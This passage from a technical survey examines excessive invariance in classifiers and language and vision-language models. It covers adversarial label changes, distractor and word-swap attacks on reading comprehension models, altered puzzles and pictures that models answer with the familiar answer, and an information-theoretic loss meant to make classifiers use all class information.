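Which pictures are invalid depends on the network attacked, so each new network would need fresh labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also relabelled only the pictures that their network misclassified, so leaving out the invalid ones could only raise its score. A fair comparison would need labels for at least a sample of the pictures that it classified correctly. The amount of labelling is manageable, since the three people in the study made 15,774 judgments in all, including those on unaltered pictures, whereas labelling every picture that an attack generates along the way would take millions.

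Automatic filters would take less effort. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used SSIM to reject low-quality attacked pictures before testing several defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This may remove pictures too distorted to recognise, but a deceptive picture can be clear. Sharif and colleagues give an example in which one actor's face was swapped for another's. The SSIM between the original and the face swap was 0.95, compared with 0.87 between the original and a version with random noise. A filter based on SSIM could therefore accept the face swap and reject the noisy picture, which still shows the right person.

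*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of similarity, including pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's internal features, with people's judgments of when a change to a picture first becomes noticeable. None of the measures matched those judgments. Even one that did would not show whether the label had changed, because a change can be obvious without altering the class. A model such as GPT-4 can be used as the filter to judge the class directly, but GPT-4 gave the original label to far fewer attacked pictures than people did. Newer models would probably do better, though any model used this way might have invariance errors of its own.

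Smaller radii would exclude some label changes. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people below some threshold, but point out that attacks that small might also fail to fool the networks. Using a smaller radius for every picture would weaken the test for the large majority of pictures, in which nobody has found a label change at 8/255.

Sharif and colleagues therefore suggest a separate threshold for each picture, which would require a reliable automatic method or human feedback on each. Researchers could start with the 727 invalid pictures and reduce the radius until people recognised the original object again. This would only correct label changes that an attack had already found, so the remaining balls could still contain undiscovered ones.

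Certified accuracy needs a similar check, which could be a report of how many certified balls are known to contain a picture that people would label differently. On MNIST at radius 0.4, most of them contain one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison was about 40%, and only 7.27% of the test pictures became invalid in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The certified pictures and the invalid ones probably overlap little, if at all, because a picture on which a strong network fails is likely to be hard to certify. Certificates for photographs may therefore force few invariance errors at present, although a deliberate search for label changes could find more.

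The deceptive pictures could also help test other networks, as the altered digits did on MNIST. If a network still labeled a picture "horse" after it had been changed to look like a dog, it would be making an invariance error inside the standard radius.

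## Text models that ignore changed words

Changing one word is often enough to alter the correct label of a text, while finding a small change that does the same to a photograph takes a careful search. For example, adding "not" or "almost", or substituting a different name, can change the right answer to a question. Text therefore has no obvious counterpart to the norm ball, so researchers list the edits an attacker may make, such as replacing a word with its antonym.

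Excessive invariance in language models has three names. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) calls it undersensitivity, *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) calls it over-stability, and *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls it obstinacy. Chen and colleagues define an obstinate example much as Tramèr and colleagues define an invariance adversarial example, but with a set of permitted word swaps in place of the norm ball. They also trained models against both obstinacy and the opposite error, in which the model's answer changes although the true label does not.

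Most of the early experiments used models from before 2021. Their error rates are history and do not describe current large models.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, blamed over-stability for the mistakes models made when a paragraph contained an extra sentence. They used SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

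1. Alter the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
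4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any statement that contradicts the real answer. Of the remaining versions, add the one that most harms the model's answer to the end of the paragraph.

The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. With the added sentence, the average score across sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's score fell from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst of the approved versions of the sentence, but only to 89.2% with a version chosen at random. In the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence.

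These are sensitivity errors, because the correct answer stayed the same and the model's answer changed. But Jia and Liang thought the cause was insensitivity to meaning. In their view, the models couldn't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it, so the difference between ABC and NBC hardly affected them.

Changing the question instead of the paragraph would test this directly. With the added sentence still in place, the correct answer to a question about NBC and foreign distribution is "Central Park". If the model gives that answer both to this question and to the original one about ABC and domestic distribution, it has made an invariance error. Jia and Liang report no such test, so their diagnosis was plausible but based on indirect evidence.

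Training on distractor sentences raised one model's F1 under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. But the retrained model scored only 39.2% when the distractor came at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

### Deleting words while the answer stays the same

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called input reduction to measure how much of a question a model needs.

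1. For each word, estimate how much the model's confidence in its original answer would fall if that word were missing.
2. Delete the word with the smallest estimated fall.
3. Repeat until any further deletion would change the answer.

To find even shorter inputs, they used a beam search, which follows several promising sequences of deletions at once.

One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

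Feng and colleagues also reduced sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and questions about pictures from the VQA dataset. For each SNLI pair, a model decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers reduced only the second sentence. They then gave original and reduced inputs to two groups of people.

| Task | Average words left | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
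|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76% | 28% |
| SNLI, neither | | 55% | 53% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76% | 61% |

The models' accuracy did not fall, because the method only allows deletions that preserve the model's answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label. This is too strong for SNLI, where people still recognised 61% of the contradictions, well above the 33% expected from guessing. A single word can be enough to indicate a contradiction, as "sleeping" would after a sentence about people dancing.

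The first deletion can reveal more than the last. In one example, a paragraph says where each of two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The method deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence hardly changed, even though a reader of the otherwise intact question could no longer tell which team it was about.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, replaced words instead of deleting them. A visual question answering model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same. With no question, the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, so many of its answers must have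 come from the picture alone.

### Does a nonsense question have a right answer?

An oracle might return ⊥ (no valid label) for the question "did", and perhaps for one about spherical bricks. If it does, a model that keeps its old answer has not made an invariance error under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. Welbl and colleagues raise a similar objection to input reduction, that it is unclear how a model should behave on unnatural text.

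Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, argue that a reliable model should choose a label at random, with low confidence, when its input is meaningless. They took MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, and alphabetically sorted the words in the second sentence of each pair. Crowd workers judged about 94% of a sample of the sorted sentences meaningless. But RoBERTa, a language model of the time, kept its original prediction for 79% of the pairs, and its confidence averaged about 95%.

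We can reasonably expect a model to have low confidence when the words are sorted, but not to choose a label at random. Sorted words still reveal the topic, so a person who had to guess would probably match the original label more often than chance. Gupta and colleagues asked people only whether the sentences made sense, so we can't compare the 79% with human performance. The result is better evidence of overconfidence than of excessive invariance.

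*Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020) requires only that a model not become more confident as words are deleted, so it doesn't need a correct answer for the shortened text. It verifies this for one type of model that compares sentences, using interval bound propagation, the method used to certify constant predictions for images.

Another solution is to let models respond "no answer". SQuAD2.0, a later version of SQuAD, includes over 43,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, and models learn to reject them. If an edit makes a question unanswerable, the correct response changes to "no answer", and a model that repeats its old answer is wrong.

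### The undersensitivity attack

Welbl and colleagues used this option to look for invariance errors on complete questions. They attacked BERT, a language model widely used at the time, which they had trained on SQuAD2.0. One version of the attack replaces names with others of the same type, so "Italy" in "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" might become "Las Vegas". The other replaces words with others of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". The replacements came from Wikipedia, with an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.

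The search starts from the original question and repeats these steps:

1. Try a random selection of replacements, at most 256 per step in the larger searches.
2. Stop if any new question makes the model *more* confident in its old answer than it was originally.
3. Otherwise keep the five most promising questions and make a further replacement in each, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The second step makes the test stricter than the definition of an invariance error, which only requires that the answer stay the same. For example, one paragraph reports that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo" at 98% confidence. When the adversarial attack replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the paragraph no longer contained an answer, but BERT's confidence in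 "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

Word swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a single round of 32 replacements, and on up to 95% with larger searches. Name swaps succeeded on 34% with the smallest search and on just over half with the largest. These figures leave out questions to which BERT originally gave no answer.

However, many of the new questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each type:

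| | Word swaps | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the correct answer has changed | 51% | 84% |
| Same correct answer as before | 15% | 5% |
| Incoherent | 24% | 5% |
| Grammatical error | 10% | 6% |

If these samples are typical, the largest searches found a valid attack on about 48% of questions with word swaps (0.95 × 0.51) and 46% with name swaps (0.547 × 0.84), so the apparent advantage of word swaps almost disappears. Both figures could be too low, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid question if it had continued.

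Not all of these are invariance errors in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, which requires the original answer to be correct. BERT's original answer exactly matched a recorded one for only 56.4% of the vulnerable questions. BERT was also less confident in its original answers to these questions, averaging 72.9% compared with 83.8% for the others. The rule about higher confidence may partly explain this gap, since a low confidence is easier to exceed.

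### Training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues tested two defences. In data augmentation, they added questions with randomly swapped names to the training set and labelled them "no answer". In their version of adversarial training, they added only swaps that had fooled the current model, with the same label. Adversarial training for images assumes that a change leaves the correct label the same, whereas both of these defences assume that a swap changes it. This assumption is also sometimes wrong, since 5% of the name swaps left the answer unchanged.

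| BERT on SQuAD2.0 | Attack success, 32 replacements per step | Attack success, 256 per step | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% |

Overall F1 stayed at about 76.5% in all three cases. The defences also worked on names absent from the training swaps, where the larger search had attack success rates of 20.7% and 23.8%. On NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles, data augmentation reduced attack success from 37.3% to 20.8%, and adversarial training to 29.1%.

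Some of this improvement may come from rejecting more questions. A model that rejected every question would never make an undersensitivity error, and data augmentation lowered BERT's F1 on answerable questions by about five points.

An experiment in which every question had an answer suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on paragraphs with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "How many" question. A model can answer these without reading the rest of the question. The test paragraphs contained several candidates. Data augmentation raised F1 from 48.0% to 58.9% for numbers, from 58.2% to 65.6% for dates and from 63.1% to 66.6% for people.

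It also raised BERT's F1 on Jia and Liang's distractor paragraphs from 66.0% to 70.3%. This modest gain supports their diagnosis, because training a model to notice changed names in a question also made distractors less effective.

Better language models were also less vulnerable. Without any special defence, RoBERTa was fooled by the largest name-swap search on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions that fooled RoBERTa.

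### Edits with a known new answer

People can avoid faulty attacks by writing the edits themselves. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer. For example, one edit changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" in a sentence about an astronaut's career progressing normally, which reversed the order of events. A **contrast set** is a group of such edits to one original. The experts did not tailor their edits to any model's mistakes, just as Tramèr and colleagues' attack on digits did not use the classifier.

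Models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals in all ten datasets. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a paragraph, F1 fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. People did about as well on the edited examples as on the originals in three of the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, and 6.8 points worse in the fourth.

A model that gets an edited example wrong hasn't necessarily kept its old answer, so these drops don't directly measure excessive invariance. Film reviews are an exception because they have only two labels, positive and negative, so a model that classifies the original correctly and the reversed review incorrectly has kept its old answer. BERT misclassified 15.8% of the edited reviews, so it made this error on at most that share. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, good results on a contrast set can't prove that a model handles all nearby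 changes correctly.

In dialogue there may be many acceptable replies, which makes errors harder to count. Niu and Bansal negated verbs or inserted antonyms in technical-support conversations, for example changing "install" to "uninstall". Their two models' F1 scores against the original replies did not change significantly, but the scores were only about 4–6% before the changes, so this is weak evidence that the models ignored them. Comparing the replies directly is more informative. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, one model's replies before and after negation scored 0.69. Swapping neighbouring words gave 0.71, so reversing the meaning affected the replies hardly more than a small change in word order did.

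Niu and Bansal also studied two chatbots that had to find the one entry their private lists had in common. The chatbots succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% when random words replaced everything in the messages except the names of people, schools and so on.

The clearest count of invariance errors comes from Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*. They generated football reports in which one player scores the farthest goal, then inserted words such as "almost" or "was prevented from" so that the goal never happened and the correct answer became another player. They also made a shortened version of each report without the modified sentence, to check that a model could otherwise handle the question. When a model answered correctly on both the original and the shortened report, it answered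 correctly on the modified report only 19% of the time on average. People answered correctly on 87% of a sample of modified reports.

The models failed in 81% of these cases, and in 82% of those failures they gave the old answer. They therefore made an invariance error in about two thirds of the cases (0.81 × 0.82).

The models' training data may explain why they ignore changed words. Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 questions from four datasets in which a modifier such as "almost" appeared close to the answer, and found only one where the modifier changed the answer. When they trained a BERT model on 12,000 original reports and their modified versions, its score rose to 98%, partly because of regularities in how they had generated the reports.

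## Large language and vision-language models that answer the familiar question

The language models that overlooked "almost" in football reports date from before 2021. Much larger models have since made the same kind of error, especially on altered versions of well-known problems or pictures, where they give the answer to the original. The newest models do this far less often on some tests but not on others. It is unclear how often they fail to detect the change and how often they detect it but still give a memorised answer.

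### One flipped word in a programming problem

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They edited each problem up to ten times in succession. One series of edits deleted text, another replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, and a third changed the task by flipping single words, such as "max" to "min". Ismailov and Asanova ran each of the models' 11,853 programs on the tests for the *original* problem.

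After word flips, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, but a program can also fail the old tests because it is wrong, and the models already failed on 8–15% of the unedited problems. The 46% are not necessarily all errors either. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models tested, chose the replacement words, and some of the edited problems may have been compatible with the old tests. Nobody wrote tests for the edited problems, so the study doesn't measure how often the models solved them.

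The prompts also included a function name that described the original task. For example, the text might now ask for the smallest value while the function was still called "find_max". A programmer would probably ask which was the mistake, but the models had to return code. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The fairer figure is 34%, because some of the apparent insensitivity was a response to contradictory instructions.

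Models that reason at length before answering did no better. After word flips, their programs passed the old tests 1.6 percentage points more often than those of the ordinary models, a statistically insignificant difference. But Ismailov and Asanova ran these models only with the function names hidden, so we don't know how the models would handle the contradiction.

The deletion results are harder to interpret. With 90% of the text deleted and the function name intact, 85% of the programs still passed. Ismailov and Asanova call deletion harmless noise that a model should ignore or ask about, yet they also criticise the models for passing when "they should fail". Passing here is not an invariance error, because deleting text does not give a problem a new correct answer. If the remaining words and the function name identify a well-known exercise, solving it is reasonable, and if they don't,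 an oracle would return ⊥. The amount deleted is also uncertain, because each step of the method, as the paper describes it, removes 10% of the *remaining* text, which would leave about 35% after ten steps.

### Mathematics problems and puzzles

People can check the new answer to an altered mathematics problem. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had mathematically trained annotators write two slightly edited versions of each. The answer changes in both versions, but the original method of solution fails on only one.

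| Model | Original | New answer, same method | New answer, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The middle column shows that these models did more than recite answers, because every recited answer would have been wrong. The drop in the last column is weaker evidence of excessive invariance than it looks, because the annotators also made those problems harder.

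One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must have sat next to both the first and the third. If the three sat in consecutive seats, the second presenter has a 1/3 chance of having been in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and in about three of those ten it mistook the new condition for the old one. After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that such mistakes made up 40% of o1-mini's errors. That would be at most about 9% of the problems, and the sample is very small.

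In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoided added difficulty by making famous puzzles easier. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

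Malek and colleagues also reworded the easy versions without changing their logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams. The table gives scores on the 64 puzzles that had all three versions.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
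| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested did better on the reworded puzzles, so resemblance to the famous version caused some of their failures. But o1 still failed on 41% of them, down from 50% before the rewording. Unless it recognised the famous puzzles despite the rewording, memory accounts for only a small part of its failures.

Other tests found similar errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models it tested scored nearly perfectly on the originals but much lower on the variants, often giving the stock solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly answered that their number would stay the same, while a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and reverted to the Fibonacci sequence. Newer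 models have replaced most of those tested, so these scores apply to models from 2024 and 2025.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading vision-language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered pictures of familiar things. The alterations included a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, a third leg on birds, a fifth leg on mammals, and similar changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

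Even the 17% average overstates the models' accuracy, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered. Without that task, the average is about 11%. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, depending on the conditions, and could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

These are clear invariance errors, except that the changes have no distance bound. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points. Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy to 38%, probably because it left fewer cues to the familiar subject. GPT-5, a later model, averaged 30.72%. It was correct on 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the altered animals.

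### What has improved in 2026

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, provide the best evidence of progress. They made 687 pairs of pictures in which a small change, such as adding an object to be counted or moving the endpoint of a path, changes the correct answer to a question. For pairs in which a model got at least one picture right, they measured how often it gave the same answer to both, which is an invariance error.

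| Model | Year | Both pictures right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 41.6% | 2.9% |

The error has become much rarer, though Kimi K2.6 changed its answer almost every time and was still often wrong. Some models also did worse when they saw the altered picture in the same conversation, after answering the question about the original. In that setting, Qwen3.6-Plus got both pictures right in 49.3% of pairs, down from 80.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score hardly changed.

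Three quarters of these pairs are computer-generated diagrams, which have no well-known answer. Results are much worse on familiar subjects. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, and they did so far more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

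Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning by default, so these figures may understate what the newest models can do. Switching it on for four openly available models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, but they did not try this with the study's two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The effect also varies with the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15.1% on altered ones, where it gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time. On industrial pictures, it scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

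### Is a recited answer the same failure?

The definition of an invariance error depends only on the model's answers, so a model that recognises a chicken and recites "two legs" makes an invariance error when the chicken has three. Recitation is therefore one cause of excessive invariance, not an alternative to it. But a model that recites should fail mainly on inputs that resemble something familiar, whereas a model that can't detect the change should also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

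One way to separate the two is to make the same change to an unfamiliar input, as Malek and colleagues did by rewording puzzles. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with optical illusions such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. They altered the pictures so that the correct answer reversed, and made matching pictures without the parts that cause the illusion.

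GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% when the illusions were altered, but only from 96.55% to 52.24% when the matching pictures were. The familiar illusion therefore about doubled the drop. The 44-point drop on the matching pictures suggests that GPT-5 also had trouble seeing the change itself. The Qwen models' accuracy dropped less on the illusions than on the matching pictures, which suggests weak vision more than memory.

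A model's answers can also follow a pattern that it did not memorise. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern they had invented, which the models could not have learned from the internet. They then changed one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

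Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the change reaches the model at all. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that passes a picture through a vision encoder and then a language model. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, so the encoder represented them differently, whereas it might give a feature-matched pair matching representations. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Like Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network, it kept the information without using it. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five.

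Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured insensitivity by blurring the part of the picture that the question was about, which does not rely on the question having a famous answer. Across six models and three test collections, the blur barely changed the models' output probabilities for 40–97% of the questions. On 83 such questions, a simple classifier could usually detect the blur from the encoder's output, but the models' top answer changed only 2–11% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the leg test, because detecting blur does not require knowing the answer, and a blurred object may still be recognisable, in which case the old answer is still right.

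A few worked examples might help when a learned expectation overrides an ability the model already has. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 2026) put 16 examples in the prompt, balancing normal and altered pictures where possible. The largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and only 2.9 on normal ones, which is good evidence that it could already detect many of the changes. On leg counting, though, it gained 29.4 points on altered pictures and lost 6.3 on normal ones, so the examples may also have made it more likely to give unusual answers.

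Examples do not help every model. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one example of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal, its accuracy on altered animals rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its responses sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were correct. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, and to 60.8% with stronger labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs.

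The programming test could distinguish the explanations in a similar way. Researchers could rename the function to match the flipped word, write new tests for the edited problem, and make the same flip in an unpublished problem of equal difficulty. A model that failed only on the LeetCode version would probably be recalling the original solution, while one that failed equally on both would be overlooking the changed word.

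## Loss functions that make a classifier use all the class information

Several of the networks described so far kept information about the class without using it. For example, the unused outputs of the invertible digit network predicted the digit slightly better than its logits did. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't encourage a classifier to use more class information than it needs to predict the label. They propose a loss that also penalises leaving class information unused. Other researchers have tried to stop networks from giving different inputs the same features.

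### Why one clue is enough

The argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty about y is 1 bit, so I(y; z) is 1 bit if z always reveals the class and 0 if z is unrelated to it.

Suppose each input has two binary features, a and b, and both equal the label throughout the training data. A network computes its logits from a alone.

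| | I(y; a), used | I(y; b), unused | I(y; a and b together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After someone replaces a with a coin flip | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The network can bring the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as it likes by trusting a, and using b as well could not improve on that. But once a is random, the classifier can only guess, although b still reveals the class. (Overly robust features can play the role of a.)

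The loss allows this outcome but doesn't require it, since a network that used both features would do equally well. But training can favour the easier feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured how strongly each example changed a network's weights during training on online comments. For an ordinary classifier, the influence of the examples that fitted the shortcut quickly fell towards zero. Once the network can use the shortcut to classify these examples confidently, they provide almost no pressure to learn anything else.

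### Removing the label from the unused variables

In the invertible network, the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n together contain everything in the picture x. The chain rule of mutual information therefore gives two ways to divide up the label information:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

or, starting from the nuisance variables instead,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The bar means "given", so I(y; z_s | z_n) is the information about y that the logits add when the nuisance variables are already known. Ordinary training raises I(y; z_s), which is already at its maximum of 1 bit in the example. In the second sum, I(y; z_n) is 1 bit and I(y; z_s | z_n) is 0, because a adds no information about y once b is known. The data fix the total, so lowering I(y; z_n) has to raise I(y; z_s | z_n).

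To lower it, Jacobsen and colleagues add a second classifier that sees only the nuisance variables. Let p_s be the probability that the logits give to the correct label, and p_n the probability that the second classifier gives to it. Their *independence cross-entropy* is

min over the network, max over the second classifier, of [ −log p_s + log p_n ]

The second classifier adjusts its weights to raise p_n, while the network adjusts its own to raise p_s and lower p_n. If p_s and p_n are both 0.99, the loss is 0. If p_s stays at 0.99 but the second classifier does no better than chance on the ten digits, p_n is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01 − 2.30 = −2.29. The network therefore lowers its loss by making the label harder for the second classifier to predict.

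The method needs an invertible network because an ordinary one could make the second classifier fail by deleting b, whereas an invertible one has to keep b somewhere in its outputs.

Jacobsen and colleagues also subtract a likelihood term, which makes the full loss

independence cross-entropy − Σₖ log( pₖ(z_n,k) × |det J| )

Here z_n,k is the k-th nuisance variable and pₖ is a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. J is the matrix of the network's derivatives, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or shrinks volumes. Including the determinant prevents the network from giving every picture a high likelihood by squeezing its outputs together. The term makes training more stable and helps make the nuisance variables statistically independent of the logits.

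### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when someone changes the pictures after training. It supposes that training has succeeded completely, so that I(y; z_n) = 0 on the training data, and it makes two assumptions about the changed pictures:

1. The nuisance variables do not become more informative about the label.
2. I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), so knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative.

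By the theorem, the logits then carry as much label information on the changed pictures as the whole picture did in training. In the proof, the first assumption keeps I(y; z_n) at zero, so by the chain rule all the label information is in I(y; z_s | z_n). By the second assumption, this is at most I(y; z_s). The logits can't contain more label information than the picture they come from, so the two amounts are equal.

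This proves that the logits contain all the label information that remains in the changed pictures. The stated result also requires the assumption that the change preserves all the label information. For example, erasing both a and b satisfies the theorem's two existing assumptions, but the logits then carry 0 bits, not the 1 bit stated in the theorem. This missing assumption is reasonable when a person could still read every changed digit.

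The two stated assumptions are also stronger than they seem. A network could set z_s = a, and set z_n to 0 if a and b agree and 1 if they differ. This network is invertible because a and z_n together determine b. In the training data a and b always agree, so z_n is always 0 and carries no information about the label. The independence cross-entropy is then as low as possible, yet the logits still depend only on a. The likelihood term doesn't exclude this solution either, because a constant z_n is independent of the logits.

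Replacing a with a coin flip reduces this classifier to guessing, as it does the original one. The theorem does not apply because z_s and z_n each reveal nothing about the label but together determine it, which violates the second assumption. If a is instead set to 0 in every picture, z_n becomes equal to b, which violates the first assumption. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that removing or randomising a planted clue rules out such joint effects between the clue and the digit. They are right, but the theorem requires that z_s and z_n have no such joint effects, and that depends on how the network has encoded the clue and the digit.

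Mutual information also doesn't measure accuracy. If someone swapped the two values of a, the logits would still carry a full bit of information about the label, but the classifier would be wrong every time.

### Results on digits

On ordinary MNIST digits, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39%, but raised the error of a classifier trained on the nuisance variables from 0.34% to 27.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they have removed most of the label information, but guessing would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the nuisance variables must still contain at least 1.6 of the roughly 3.3 bits that identify a digit. The theorem's assumption that I(y; z_n) = 0 was therefore far from true.

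Metameric sampling, which replaces one digit's nuisance variables with another's, gave a better result. With the new loss, it changed the handwriting style but not the digit, at least in the examples Jacobsen and colleagues published.

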